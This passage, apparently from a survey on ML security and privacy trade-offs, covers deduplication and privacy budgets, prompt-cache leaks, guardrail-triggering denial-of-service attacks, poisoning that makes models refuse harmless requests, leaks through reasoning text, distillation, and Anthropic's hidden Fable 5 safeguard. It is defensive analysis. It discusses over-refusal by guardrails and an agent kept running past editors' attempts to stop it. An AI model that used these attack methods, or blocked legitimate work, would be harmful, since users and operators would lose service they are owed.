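The exact estimates deserve some caution, because even if an attack made no errors on 128 models, counting its successes could prove a budget of only about 4. The higher figures presumably depend on assumptions about how results vary from model to model. But there is good reason to attribute the excess to the filter. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the best audits of this training method alone give estimates within about 30% of the stated budget. A correct lower bound cannot exceed a valid budget, so estimates several times higher suggest that the stated budget does not apply to the whole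 system.

### Extending the guarantee to the filter

A developer could try to include the filter in the proof. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculated how much privacy such preparation costs. The cost depends on how many other records one record can affect, and how much it can change them. For the Laplace mechanism, which adds random noise to a computed result, they found that the budget for the whole procedure is at most

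ε(1 + ηp).

Here p is the largest number of records that one record can affect, and η is how far each of them can move. Deleting a record counts as a distance of 1.

Suppose ε is 1 and p is 20. Deleting near-copies then raises the budget to 21. If the tool instead replaces every near-copy with the average of its group, each record might move by only 0.01, which would raise the budget to 1.2. But the data would still contain as many copies as before, so this would do little to stop the model from memorising them.

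Hu and colleagues argue that the harm is usually small because realistic datasets contain few large groups of near-copies. They regard a dataset in which one record can cause nearly all the others to be deleted as pathological and of little practical interest. That may be true of untampered data, but an attacker who plants near-copies creates such a dataset on purpose.

They also describe a repair for pathological cases. Before training, the developer measures how far the dataset is from a pathological one, adds noise to the measurement, and stops if the result is too small. They worked this out in detail for another kind of preparation, which keeps only the directions in which the records vary most, and say the approach carries over. The repair would close the leak but create a new weakness, since an attacker could plant near-copies to stop the developer from training the model.

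Some filters do not weaken the guarantee. Modi and colleagues score each record using only the record itself and a model trained with differential privacy. Suppose the filter removes the two records with the highest scores:

| | Records, from highest score to lowest | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Without Z | A, B, C, D, E | C, D, E |
| With Z | Z, A, B, C, D, E | B, C, D, E |

Adding Z prevents B from being deleted but affects no other record. The datasets differ in one record both before and after filtering, so the proof still applies.

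Combining such a filter with private training left the provable budget unchanged, but the attacks tested found much less leakage. In some tests the estimated budget was close to zero, though this may mean only that existing attacks are too weak. Deduplication cannot use this method directly, because it has to compare records with one another.

### Why developers should still delete duplicates

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that developers keep deduplicating their data, because leaving duplicates in creates worse privacy risks. Models are more likely to memorise passages that are repeated in their training data and output them to other users.

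Differential privacy also gives weaker protection to people whose records are duplicated. If a person's record occurs ten times, removing that person means removing ten records, and the guarantee weakens from a factor of e^ε to e^(10ε). With ε = 1, the factor rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000.

The recommendation seems right for most developers. To exploit deduplication, an attacker must choose a target and plant records before training, while a memorised passage can leak to anyone who sends the right prompt. The risk from planted records is greatest when developers collect data from the open internet, where anyone can add them, and lower for a hospital that trains only on its own files. But a developer who advertises a privacy budget should calculate it for the data before deduplication, since those are the records people want to protect.

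### Filters that compare users' queries

An attacker looking for an image that fools a classifier may send many slightly different versions of one image. Some services therefore store a fingerprint of every query and reject new queries that are too similar to earlier ones. An attacker could avoid such a filter by opening many accounts and sending a few queries from each, so some filters compare queries across all users.

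This lets one user find out what another has sent. Suppose an employer has a photograph of an employee's skin lesion and submits it to an online diagnosis service. If the service rejects the photograph as a repeat, somebody has probably submitted it before. The researchers tested this attack with 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, half of which they had already sent to the service. The filter rejected all 1,000 repeats and none of the new images.

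A model without such a filter could not reveal this, but the attack requires a nearly identical copy of the image. The attacker also gets only one clean attempt, because his query then enters the log. He might make more mistakes on a service whose users often send similar pictures, although such filters are designed to keep false alarms rare.

A service could avoid the leak by keeping a separate log for each user, but an attacker with many accounts would then escape detection. Existing detectors of model extraction have this weakness because they do not combine queries from different users. Combining them would reveal users' queries in the same way. Systems that detect machine-written text by storing everything a model outputs have the same trade-off, since anyone could check whether the model had given a particular passage to someone else.

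Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a compromise in which the filter rejects a query only after a random number of similar ones. Suppose it picks a number from 1 to 10 for each new image. If nobody else has sent the image, the attacker's first query always gets through. If one other person has sent it, the filter rejects that query only when it has picked 1. The attack then finds 10% of earlier queries instead of all of them, still without false positives. However, people trying to fool the classifier can send up to ten similar queries before the filter stops them.

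Users can also learn about one another's queries from a shared prompt cache. The cache stores a model's intermediate results so that the service can answer faster when another prompt begins with the same text, so a fast reply can reveal that somebody has recently sent that text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in autumn 2024 and found that seven shared a cache among all users, though at least five providers made changes after a warning. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial providers now limit sharing to one organisation, workspace or account. These limits can fail when a provider adds a second cache that ignores them. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement and found that an attacker could identify with 93% accuracy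 which of several candidate prompts a victim had sent. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) proposed sharing the cache but isolating any text that several users reuse suspiciously. Sun and Xiao found that the markers this system uses to track who owns each text create a new leak. Delaying the fast reply also fails, because requests queued behind it still finish sooner. Sun and Xiao proved that if a cache reveals nothing to other customers, those customers cannot benefit from it, and only the provider keeps the savings.

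## Guardrails used to block legitimate users

A filter that compares users' queries can reveal what another user has sent. A guardrail can also harm other users more directly, because anyone who can insert triggering text into another person's request can get that request blocked. Security researchers call this kind of attack on availability a denial of service.

In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-reply whenever it would have written one of several names, including "David Mayer". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside hid that name in faint letters in a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who had not noticed the letters would not have known why. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. In a later case, people used a trigger that a developer had deliberately published.

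### Anthropic's test string

Anthropic's language model Claude can stream its replies to programs as it generates them. Since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have checked these streams for violations of Anthropic's policies. If a classifier intervenes, the reply stops and the interface returns the stop reason "refusal". According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, the interface sent no explanation with the refusal, so each application had to supply its own.

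Anthropic published a long string of letters and digits that reliably triggered a refusal, so that developers could test how their programs handled refusals without writing a prompt that really violated the policies. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check that the programs work. People run the EICAR test on their own computers, but anyone could plant Anthropic's string where somebody else's program would read it.

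That was easy because prompts often contain text from strangers. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists forms that users fill in, documents that a program looks up, the output of other software, and chats with several participants. Suppose a company uses Claude to help its staff with customer messages:

1. An attacker sends the company a message that contains the string.
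2. The company's program copies the message into the prompt.
3. The interface returns a refusal instead of an answer.
4. The program keeps the message in the stored conversation.
5. An employee asks about a different customer. The program sends the whole conversation again, including the string, and gets another refusal.

Anthropic had warned developers that refusals would continue unless they removed or changed the refused turn. If an application ignored this warning, one bad message could make every later question fail until somebody removed that message.

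Frichette blames applications that put untrusted text into prompts without safeguards, and does not consider this a vulnerability in Claude itself. That seems a little generous to Anthropic. The test used the same channel as all other text, so the interface could not distinguish a developer's test from a stranger's message. A separate setting for requesting a test refusal would have avoided the problem.

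### Site owners, Wikipedia editors and attackers

By January 2026, Lizzie Moratti (morattisec) had noticed that giving Claude a link to Anthropic's documentation page and asking what it was seemed enough to cause a refusal. She expected people to put the string in malicious files to prevent analysis, and on websites to break programs that collect pages and send them to Claude.

Some website owners have blocked Claude by adding a string to their pages that triggers its safety filters. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr says he added the string to every page of his blog because he was getting so much spam from language models. When he asked Claude about one of these pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The string also blocked readers who only wanted a summary, and it did nothing to stop spammers who used another model. A reader asked whether the string would stop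 Claude from working on his code repositories, and Aphyr thought it would.

Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent, which ran on Claude, wrote new articles even though Wikipedia prohibits using AI for that. An editor posted the string on the agent's talk page, and the agent fell silent. Less than a week later it was active again, and another editor's attempt to stop it failed. An editor then checked the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the string didn't work, but that seems to be true only of the second attempt.

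The clawtom post, which is the agent's own account and may not be reliable, explains why the problem was hard to diagnose. Scheduled sessions ended without an error message, much as they would after a timeout or a programming mistake. The logs showed policy violations, so the operator first removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but this did not help, probably because the string was still in the context stored from earlier runs. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the context and added code to replace the string before it reached the model.

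The editors and Aphyr were protecting their own sites, although they also disrupted other people's use of Claude. Other uses of the string can't be justified this way. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* gives the example of a company that uses a model to assess documents or source code. If a submitted document contains the string, the run can end before any checks are made, and the record may look like a normal completion. A supplier could use this to avoid an audit. Frichette warns that customers could stop an automated compliance check of their own accounts, and notes that the string has appeared in malware.

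Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer causes a refusal. The current version of Anthropic's page does not include the string.

### Malware that triggers ordinary guardrails

The patch removed one trigger, but an attacker can also use text that a guardrail is supposed to block. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious software package from June 2026 that opened with text about weapons. The text had no effect on the program and was meant to make an AI scanner refuse the file before reporting the malware further down.

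Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setup he tried. Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen identified the malware. In some blocked cases, the model had begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal. These results come from one file and particular settings, so they do not show which company's guardrails are easiest to trigger in general.

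The text did look like forbidden material, so the guardrail was right in a sense, but it denied a user's legitimate request for malware analysis. If the scanner treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware gets through. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an assessment that the trick works against naive systems that send files straight to a language model, but not against conventional detection methods.

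### How many harmless requests an attacker can block

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) measured how often an attacker could get harmless requests blocked by adding text that is not obviously harmful. They assumed that a user's program combines each question with a template stored in a file and sends both to an LLM service. The attacker changes the template, either by exploiting a security flaw or by tricking the user into installing a malicious template. The user sees only that the service rejects ordinary questions.

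If f is the safeguard, u a harmless question, t the original template and t′ the altered one, the attacker wants

f(u, t) = 0 and f(u, t′) = 1

for as many questions as possible, where 1 means that the safeguard blocks the request. Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of Llama Guard, a family of openly available models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They also tested Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which have no separate guardrail in these experiments but refuse requests themselves. The harmless requests included general questions, programming, mathematics and reading comprehension. The table shows the share blocked, which depended on where in the request the attacker's text appeared:

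| Safeguard | Attacker knows the weights | Attacker can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 54–96% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 80–97% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84–99% | 51–87% |
| Vicuna | 94–99.9% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | not tested | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 12–16% |

The newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. Across all seven settings in which the attacker knew the weights, the original version blocked an average of 76% of harmless requests, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 93%. Short questions were more vulnerable than long ones.

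An attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it against another, but this works best if the two are related. Texts developed against Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of harmless requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. A service that uses an openly available guardrail is therefore more exposed, because attackers can practise on an identical copy without querying the service.

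An attacker can also tamper with the model's training instead of the user's template. After training on a few poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of harmless requests. In a variant meant to make the model refuse only requests that contained a certain innocent-looking sentence, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests with that sentence. GPT-4o refused 2% and 13%, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted better because of its reasoning ability. Their experiments do not test this explanation, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model in the usual sense, because it does not work through a problem at length before answering. All the models tested are now old. Cohen's results suggest that newer systems still have the weakness, although his file used openly alarming text.

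The scenario with the altered template is somewhat artificial, since an attacker who can change files on someone's computer could do worse things. Zhang and colleagues reply that blocked requests are less conspicuous than a program that crashes. The attack is more worrying for agents that read web pages and documents, because an attacker can get text into their prompts without breaking into anything. Attackers can also delay a guardrail's verdict without changing it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that planted text could make guardrails for agents use far more computation.

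### Missed harms and false alarms

Every guardrail misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. Making it more sensitive reduces the first error but increases the second. Because most requests are harmless, blocking even a small share of them can affect many people.

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The bank can choose between a strict setting, which catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones, and a lenient setting, which catches 80% and blocks 0.1%:

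| Setting | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Lenient | 20 | about 100 | 44% |

The strict setting catches 15 more harmful requests but also raises about 900 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful request can do. The bank picks the lenient setting.

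Suppose a bank's guardrail wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary harmless requests, or about 100 a day. An attacker then gets a triggering text into a template that customers use for 5,000 harmless requests a day, and the guardrail blocks 97% of them, or 4,850. It also blocks about 95 of the other harmless requests, so the daily total rises to about 4,950. The bank could not predict this rise from its test set, which contains ordinary requests, because the guardrail still blocks only 0.1% of those.

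A larger test set would not help either, because a false-alarm rate is an average over the requests in the set, and ordinary customers almost never write the text the attacker has chosen. To measure the danger, the bank would have to add attackers' texts to harmless requests and count how many the guardrail blocks, as Zhang and colleagues did, though a better attack might block more than the bank counted.

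Zhang and colleagues tested two existing defences against manipulated prompts. One randomly changes the request to disrupt the attacker's text, and the other adds protective text optimised to counter manipulation. Both reduced the number of harmless requests that the attack blocked. But with either defence in place, the safeguards caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones when nobody was attacking. At the bank, that would mean missing more than 70 harmful requests a day and blocking about 10,000 harmless ones, twice as many as during the attack.

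### Recovering from refusals

Developers cannot yet prevent all false alarms of this kind, so an application has to recover from them by removing the text that caused the refusal or clearing the conversation history. If the text came from a web page or a shared document, the application should also stop loading that source, or the next request will fail again.

Developers can also filter out a known trigger before it enters the prompt. The operator of the Wikipedia agent did this, and clawtom proposed the same filter for NanoClaw, the software that the agent runs on. The filter checks the results of web searches and page downloads. But it recognises only known strings, and an attacker can describe a forbidden subject in many ways.

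A more general remedy is to keep untrusted text separate from the rest of the work. One process can read a web page while another plans the task, so that a refusal stops only the reading. Olejnik recommends isolating the items in a batch so that one bad document cannot stop the assessment of the others. Cohen advises clearly marking a suspicious file as material for analysis. This may stop the model from following instructions in the file, but it probably won't help much against a guardrail that reacts to the whole input, however the file is labelled.

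The application also needs a fallback for the failed request. It could use a fixed rule, ask a person, or try another model, which Anthropic now offers as a built-in option. For security checks, the fallback should be at least as thorough as the original check, because otherwise an attacker could trigger a refusal to get an easier inspection. Olejnik would mark the item "assessment incomplete". Cohen would send a refused file to conventional malware tools or a human analyst, and he treats text designed to manipulate a scanner as evidence against the file.

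Operators who monitor only errors may not notice that a guardrail is blocking legitimate users. According to the current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal arrives with the code 200, which web services use for successful requests. When a developer submits many requests as a batch, the interface also lists refused ones as "succeeded". A service could therefore refuse every request and still show an error rate of zero. Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately, and the interface now returns the policy category behind each one.

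Even a count of refusals can miss an attack on one customer. The bank's guardrail normally blocks about 180 harmful and harmless requests a day. If an attacker gets all 50 requests from one small business blocked, the total rises to about 230, and the share of all requests blocked rises from 0.18% to 0.23%. The bank could easily mistake this for an ordinary fluctuation, but the business's refusal rate has gone from almost nothing to 100%. The bank should also count refusals for each customer, template and document source. Zhang and colleagues recommend a manual check when many requests fail, and the bank could use these counts to decide where to look.

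## The costs of withholding: reasoning text, credit scores and Claude Fable 5

Withholding an output is the simplest defence against most of the attacks described so far, but the people who use that output lose it. Withholding may also protect less than the provider hopes if outsiders can get the same information another way.

### Why developers hide reasoning text

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the provider decides whether users see this reasoning text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users only a summary. OpenAI said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw text.

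Publishing the raw reasoning text can make it less useful for monitoring, because it gives a company a motive to train the model to keep the text polite and in line with company policy. The text might then no longer show what the company wants to watch for, such as signs that the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI therefore preferred not to train the text in this way and to hide it from users, though it admitted that this had disadvantages. Anthropic showed Claude's reasoning in full in early 2025 but switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models a few months later, explaining in its documentation that this was to prevent misuse.

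When reasoning text is withheld, users lose a way to find mistakes. If a model gives a programmer the wrong reason for a failed payment, the raw reasoning may show that it misread a date early on, and a summary may leave this out. Customers also pay for the full text, including the parts they can't read.

Users who want to know how the model reached its answer lose less when the raw reasoning text is withheld, because that text is an unreliable guide to its actual process. Chen, Benton and others at Anthropic (2025) added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

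### Private data in the reasoning

Hiding reasoning text can protect personal data. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied models that act as personal assistants. They invented 20 people with 26 facts each, such as age and health conditions, and asked the models whether to share each fact in eight situations. For example, an assistant should share its user's medication with a doctor but not with a travel website.

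The researchers told the models to use placeholders for personal facts in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its reasoning texts, and the other seven reasoning models did so in about 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the texts contained at least one real personal fact. Usually this happened because the model wrote down a fact, such as someone's age, in order to decide whether to share it.

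Some of this reasoning text ended up in the answers. The models continued reasoning in the answer in 5.55% of cases on average, and the worst model did so in 26.4%. An attacker who could add an instruction to the prompt could get a model to repeat its reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed a private fact that a similar attack on the prompt alone did not. Hiding the reasoning in the interface does not prevent these leaks, because the model can still copy it into the answer.

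When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers that leaked no private facts rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts containing a private fact rose by about 12 points. They also tried replacing the private facts in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer. This reduced leaks in the answers by only 3 points on average, and it made the models 8 points less likely to share facts that they should have shared.

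These experiments used open models because companies often don't release the raw reasoning text of closed ones. The private facts came from the prompt, so a user who reads her own age in the reasoning learns nothing new. Hiding the reasoning matters more when the prompt contains other people's records.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models given such records would keep them confidential. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B leaked protected information in 55% of its answers. With reasoning, it did so in 42%, but anyone who could also read the reasoning would have found a leak in 65% of its replies. Hiding the reasoning would therefore reduce exposure by 23 percentage points, to 42%. It would remove most of the exposure for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which revealed records in half of its replies but rarely in the final answer.

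Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. A filter that looks for exact phrases from the records would miss some leaks, because most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated the German, French or Italian records.

### Copying a model from its reasoning

Developers can also use reasoning text to train a rival model. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can take very little data. Muennighoff and others (2025) trained a model, s1, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning text from Google's Gemini, and it outperformed an early version of o1 at competition mathematics. The model they started with was already good, so the texts probably taught it to make better use of abilities it had. Even so, a limit on queries will do little to stop a rival who needs only a thousand texts.

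In February 2026, three American companies reported attempts to collect training material from their models. Google had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

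Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Decoder summarises what each of them wanted:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning steps, data for reinforcement learning, answers that comply with censorship |
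| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision, reconstructed reasoning |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming by agents, tool use |

MiniMax, which accounts for almost four fifths of the exchanges, was interested in programming and tool use. Both are visible in a model's ordinary output, so hiding the reasoning does little to prevent a rival from copying them. It doesn't fully protect the reasoning either, because a rival can ask for a step-by-step solution in the answer, as a student might.

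Summaries therefore make copying harder but don't stop it. To find out how much harder, someone would have to train the same model on full reasoning texts, on summaries and on answers alone, then compare the results. The companies mostly report the number of exchanges, which doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved. They also have an interest in how governments respond, and Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

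Withholding the text has also led Anthropic to add a guardrail. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* lists "reasoning_extraction" as a category of refusal, alongside cybersecurity and biology. Like any guardrail, it may block harmless requests, perhaps from users who only want to know how the model solved a problem.

### What a person refused credit may demand

AI companies can mostly decide how much reasoning text to show. A lender in the European Union has less freedom, because people there have a legal right to information about automated decisions that affect them.

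In the leading case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against it.

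The agency still gave the customer no further information. When the customer tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna refused because it thought the agency had already explained enough. The customer appealed to Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law requires.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complicated, because people need it to contest the decision.

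The bank from earlier sections could send its rejected applicant this formula, with income and debts in units of 10,000 euros:

log-odds = 0.43 + 0.50 × income − 1.20 × debts.

This would tell her little and give a rival the whole model. The Court mentioned a more useful option, telling people how a change in their data would have changed the result. The bank could send her the counterfactual explanation about debts of 9,000 euros.

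A rival could copy a model as simple as the bank's from two such letters. A larger model would take many more, and collecting them would be slow because each letter concerns a real person's application. An online service that instantly explains any made-up application reveals much more, but the ruling does not require one.

The company must explain what it *actually* applied, so a lender that publishes a simple set of rules because they make its model look fair would probably not meet the requirement.

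### Who decides what is a trade secret

Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court found that EU law does not allow such a rule.

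This seems a good compromise. The applicant gets an explanation she can use, the model stays hidden from rivals, and someone independent can check whether the explanation matches the model. But it is slow, especially for someone who only wants a phone contract, and it works only if the authority has staff who can understand the model.

The right to this information applies to fully automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. If a loan officer treats the score as only one consideration and makes her own decision, the applicant may not have this right.

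Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a "high-risk" AI system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act generally treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

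The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the definition of a high-risk system. A lawyer might argue that it applies already, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules.

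### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to make the model's answers to some requests worse without telling the user, which goes further than withholding an explanation.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, but additional classifiers restrict its use. If a classifier detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user could see this. Requests about developing frontier language models were different. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text of the system card, a 319-page safety document. It said that the safeguards for these requests would not be visible and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would limit its effectiveness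 in other ways:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that the model receives.
- *Steering vectors* shift the numbers inside the model while it works.
- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* retrains a small number of weights, or adds a few new ones.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* describe the safeguard as a secret switch to a weaker model, but the original system card ruled out such a switch.

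The current version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains why the company restricts these requests. Anthropic worries about helping other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, and its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models. The company also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. According to Anthropic, a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

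Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sets out this argument more fully in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, although he thinks the decision was a serious mistake. If the service visibly switches models, attackers learn which requests trigger the classifier. The provider then has to compensate by blocking a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. The hidden safeguard may therefore have been less disruptive for most users, judged only by the answers they received.

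### What critics objected to

Some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else use it for that purpose. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* quotes Will Brown of Prime Intellect, who felt that Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already affecting its work on running models efficiently on graphics chips.

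More people objected to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a research fellow quoted by Engadget, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user. Researchers also worried that they had paid for a model that wasn't doing what they expected.

Anthropic had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of traffic affected within those organisations could be much higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03 divided by 0.1), or at least 3% if they sent ten times the average.

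Other users also had reason to worry, because a language model sometimes gives poor answers for ordinary reasons, and a researcher who got one could not tell whether Anthropic had caused it. Mowshowitz argues that having 3% of queries come from people who fear interference does more harm than visibly switching models in 0.3% of cases.

The strongest argument for disclosure is that people act on the answers they get. A user whose request is refused can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer without being told may build on it. An outside evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 can do AI research might also have tested the weakened version unknowingly and concluded that the model was less capable than it was. In the terms used for attacks, Anthropic had accepted a loss of integrity, in the form of weakened answers, to avoid the loss of availability that refusals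 would have caused.

Altering a model while it runs can also have unintended effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, with what it calls apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase this apparent distress.

Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that Fable 5 would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 for these requests as well. By 11 June it had revised the system card. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

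Visible safeguards let the user know when a weaker model has taken over, but they still have drawbacks. Mowshowitz estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries triggered at least one of Fable 5's classifiers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. It scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5.

### What a refusal returns today

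Anthropic's apps show users which model has answered. Programs that use the interface directly get a refusal by default. The refusal includes a category, such as "cyber", "bio" or "frontier_llm", and a short explanation, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. Anthropic advises developers to show this explanation to users but not to write programs that depend on its wording, which can change. If a refusal does not fit any named category, both fields are empty.

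The user learns which policy applied, but not which part of the request caused the problem or what change would have avoided it. This is much less than the Court of Justice requires for credit decisions. The user may not have written the part that caused the problem. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the classifiers on its newer Opus models check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Outsiders can therefore block legitimate users by planting text in what the model reads.

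Anthropic has a good reason not to explain refusals in more detail. A counterfactual explanation of a refusal would be a similar request that the classifier lets through, which is what an attacker is looking for. A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual and pays off some debt usually becomes a safer borrower, but someone who rewords a dangerous request still wants the same help.

But keeping the details secret gives only limited protection. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders can approximate a guardrail's rules by observing its behaviour. Anthropic also makes probing more expensive by charging for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, namely those stopped by the classifiers for biology, distillation and frontier model development. It says that this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks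 and that these categories have the fewest false alarms. Even so, some honest customers will pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

Users still have to trust Anthropic's claim that it makes these interventions visible. The first version of the safeguard became public because Anthropic described it in the system card, and users would have had trouble proving that it existed from the answers alone. A cryptographic proof like the one in Confidential Guardian could in principle show that an answer came from a fixed set of weights, but current methods are probably far too slow for a model of this size. The proof would also have to cover the prompt, because Anthropic could otherwise change the user's request without changing the weights.

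## How to analyse these parts as one system

A bank could test its loan service against every attack described so far, but many of them would not apply. It first has to work out who could attack the service, through which outputs and for what gain. The cases differ on all of these points, and in how strong the evidence is:

| Case | What it exposes or distorts | Adversary | Access needed | Evidence |
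|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying logistic models from scores | All the weights | Customer | Confidence scores | Algebra, live test |
| Copying the last layer of OpenAI's models | Width and last-layer weights | Customer | Log-probabilities, logit bias | Live test |
| Rebuilding decision trees | The whole model | Customer | Nearest counterfactuals within chosen ranges | Theorem, laboratory test |
| Measuring the distance to a counterfactual | Presence in the training data | Customer | One counterfactual per person | Laboratory test, mostly weak results |
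| Working back from Shapley values | An applicant's answers | Reader of a letter | The letter and some queries | Algebra for linear models, live test |
| Fooling LIME and SHAP | The reasons an auditor sees | Operator | Control of the model | Laboratory test |
| Reordering confidence scores | Which cases the system answers | Someone who can alter inputs | Predicted labels, similar models | Laboratory test |
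| Faking doubt about applicants | Who gets a quick decision | Operator | Control of the model | Theorem |
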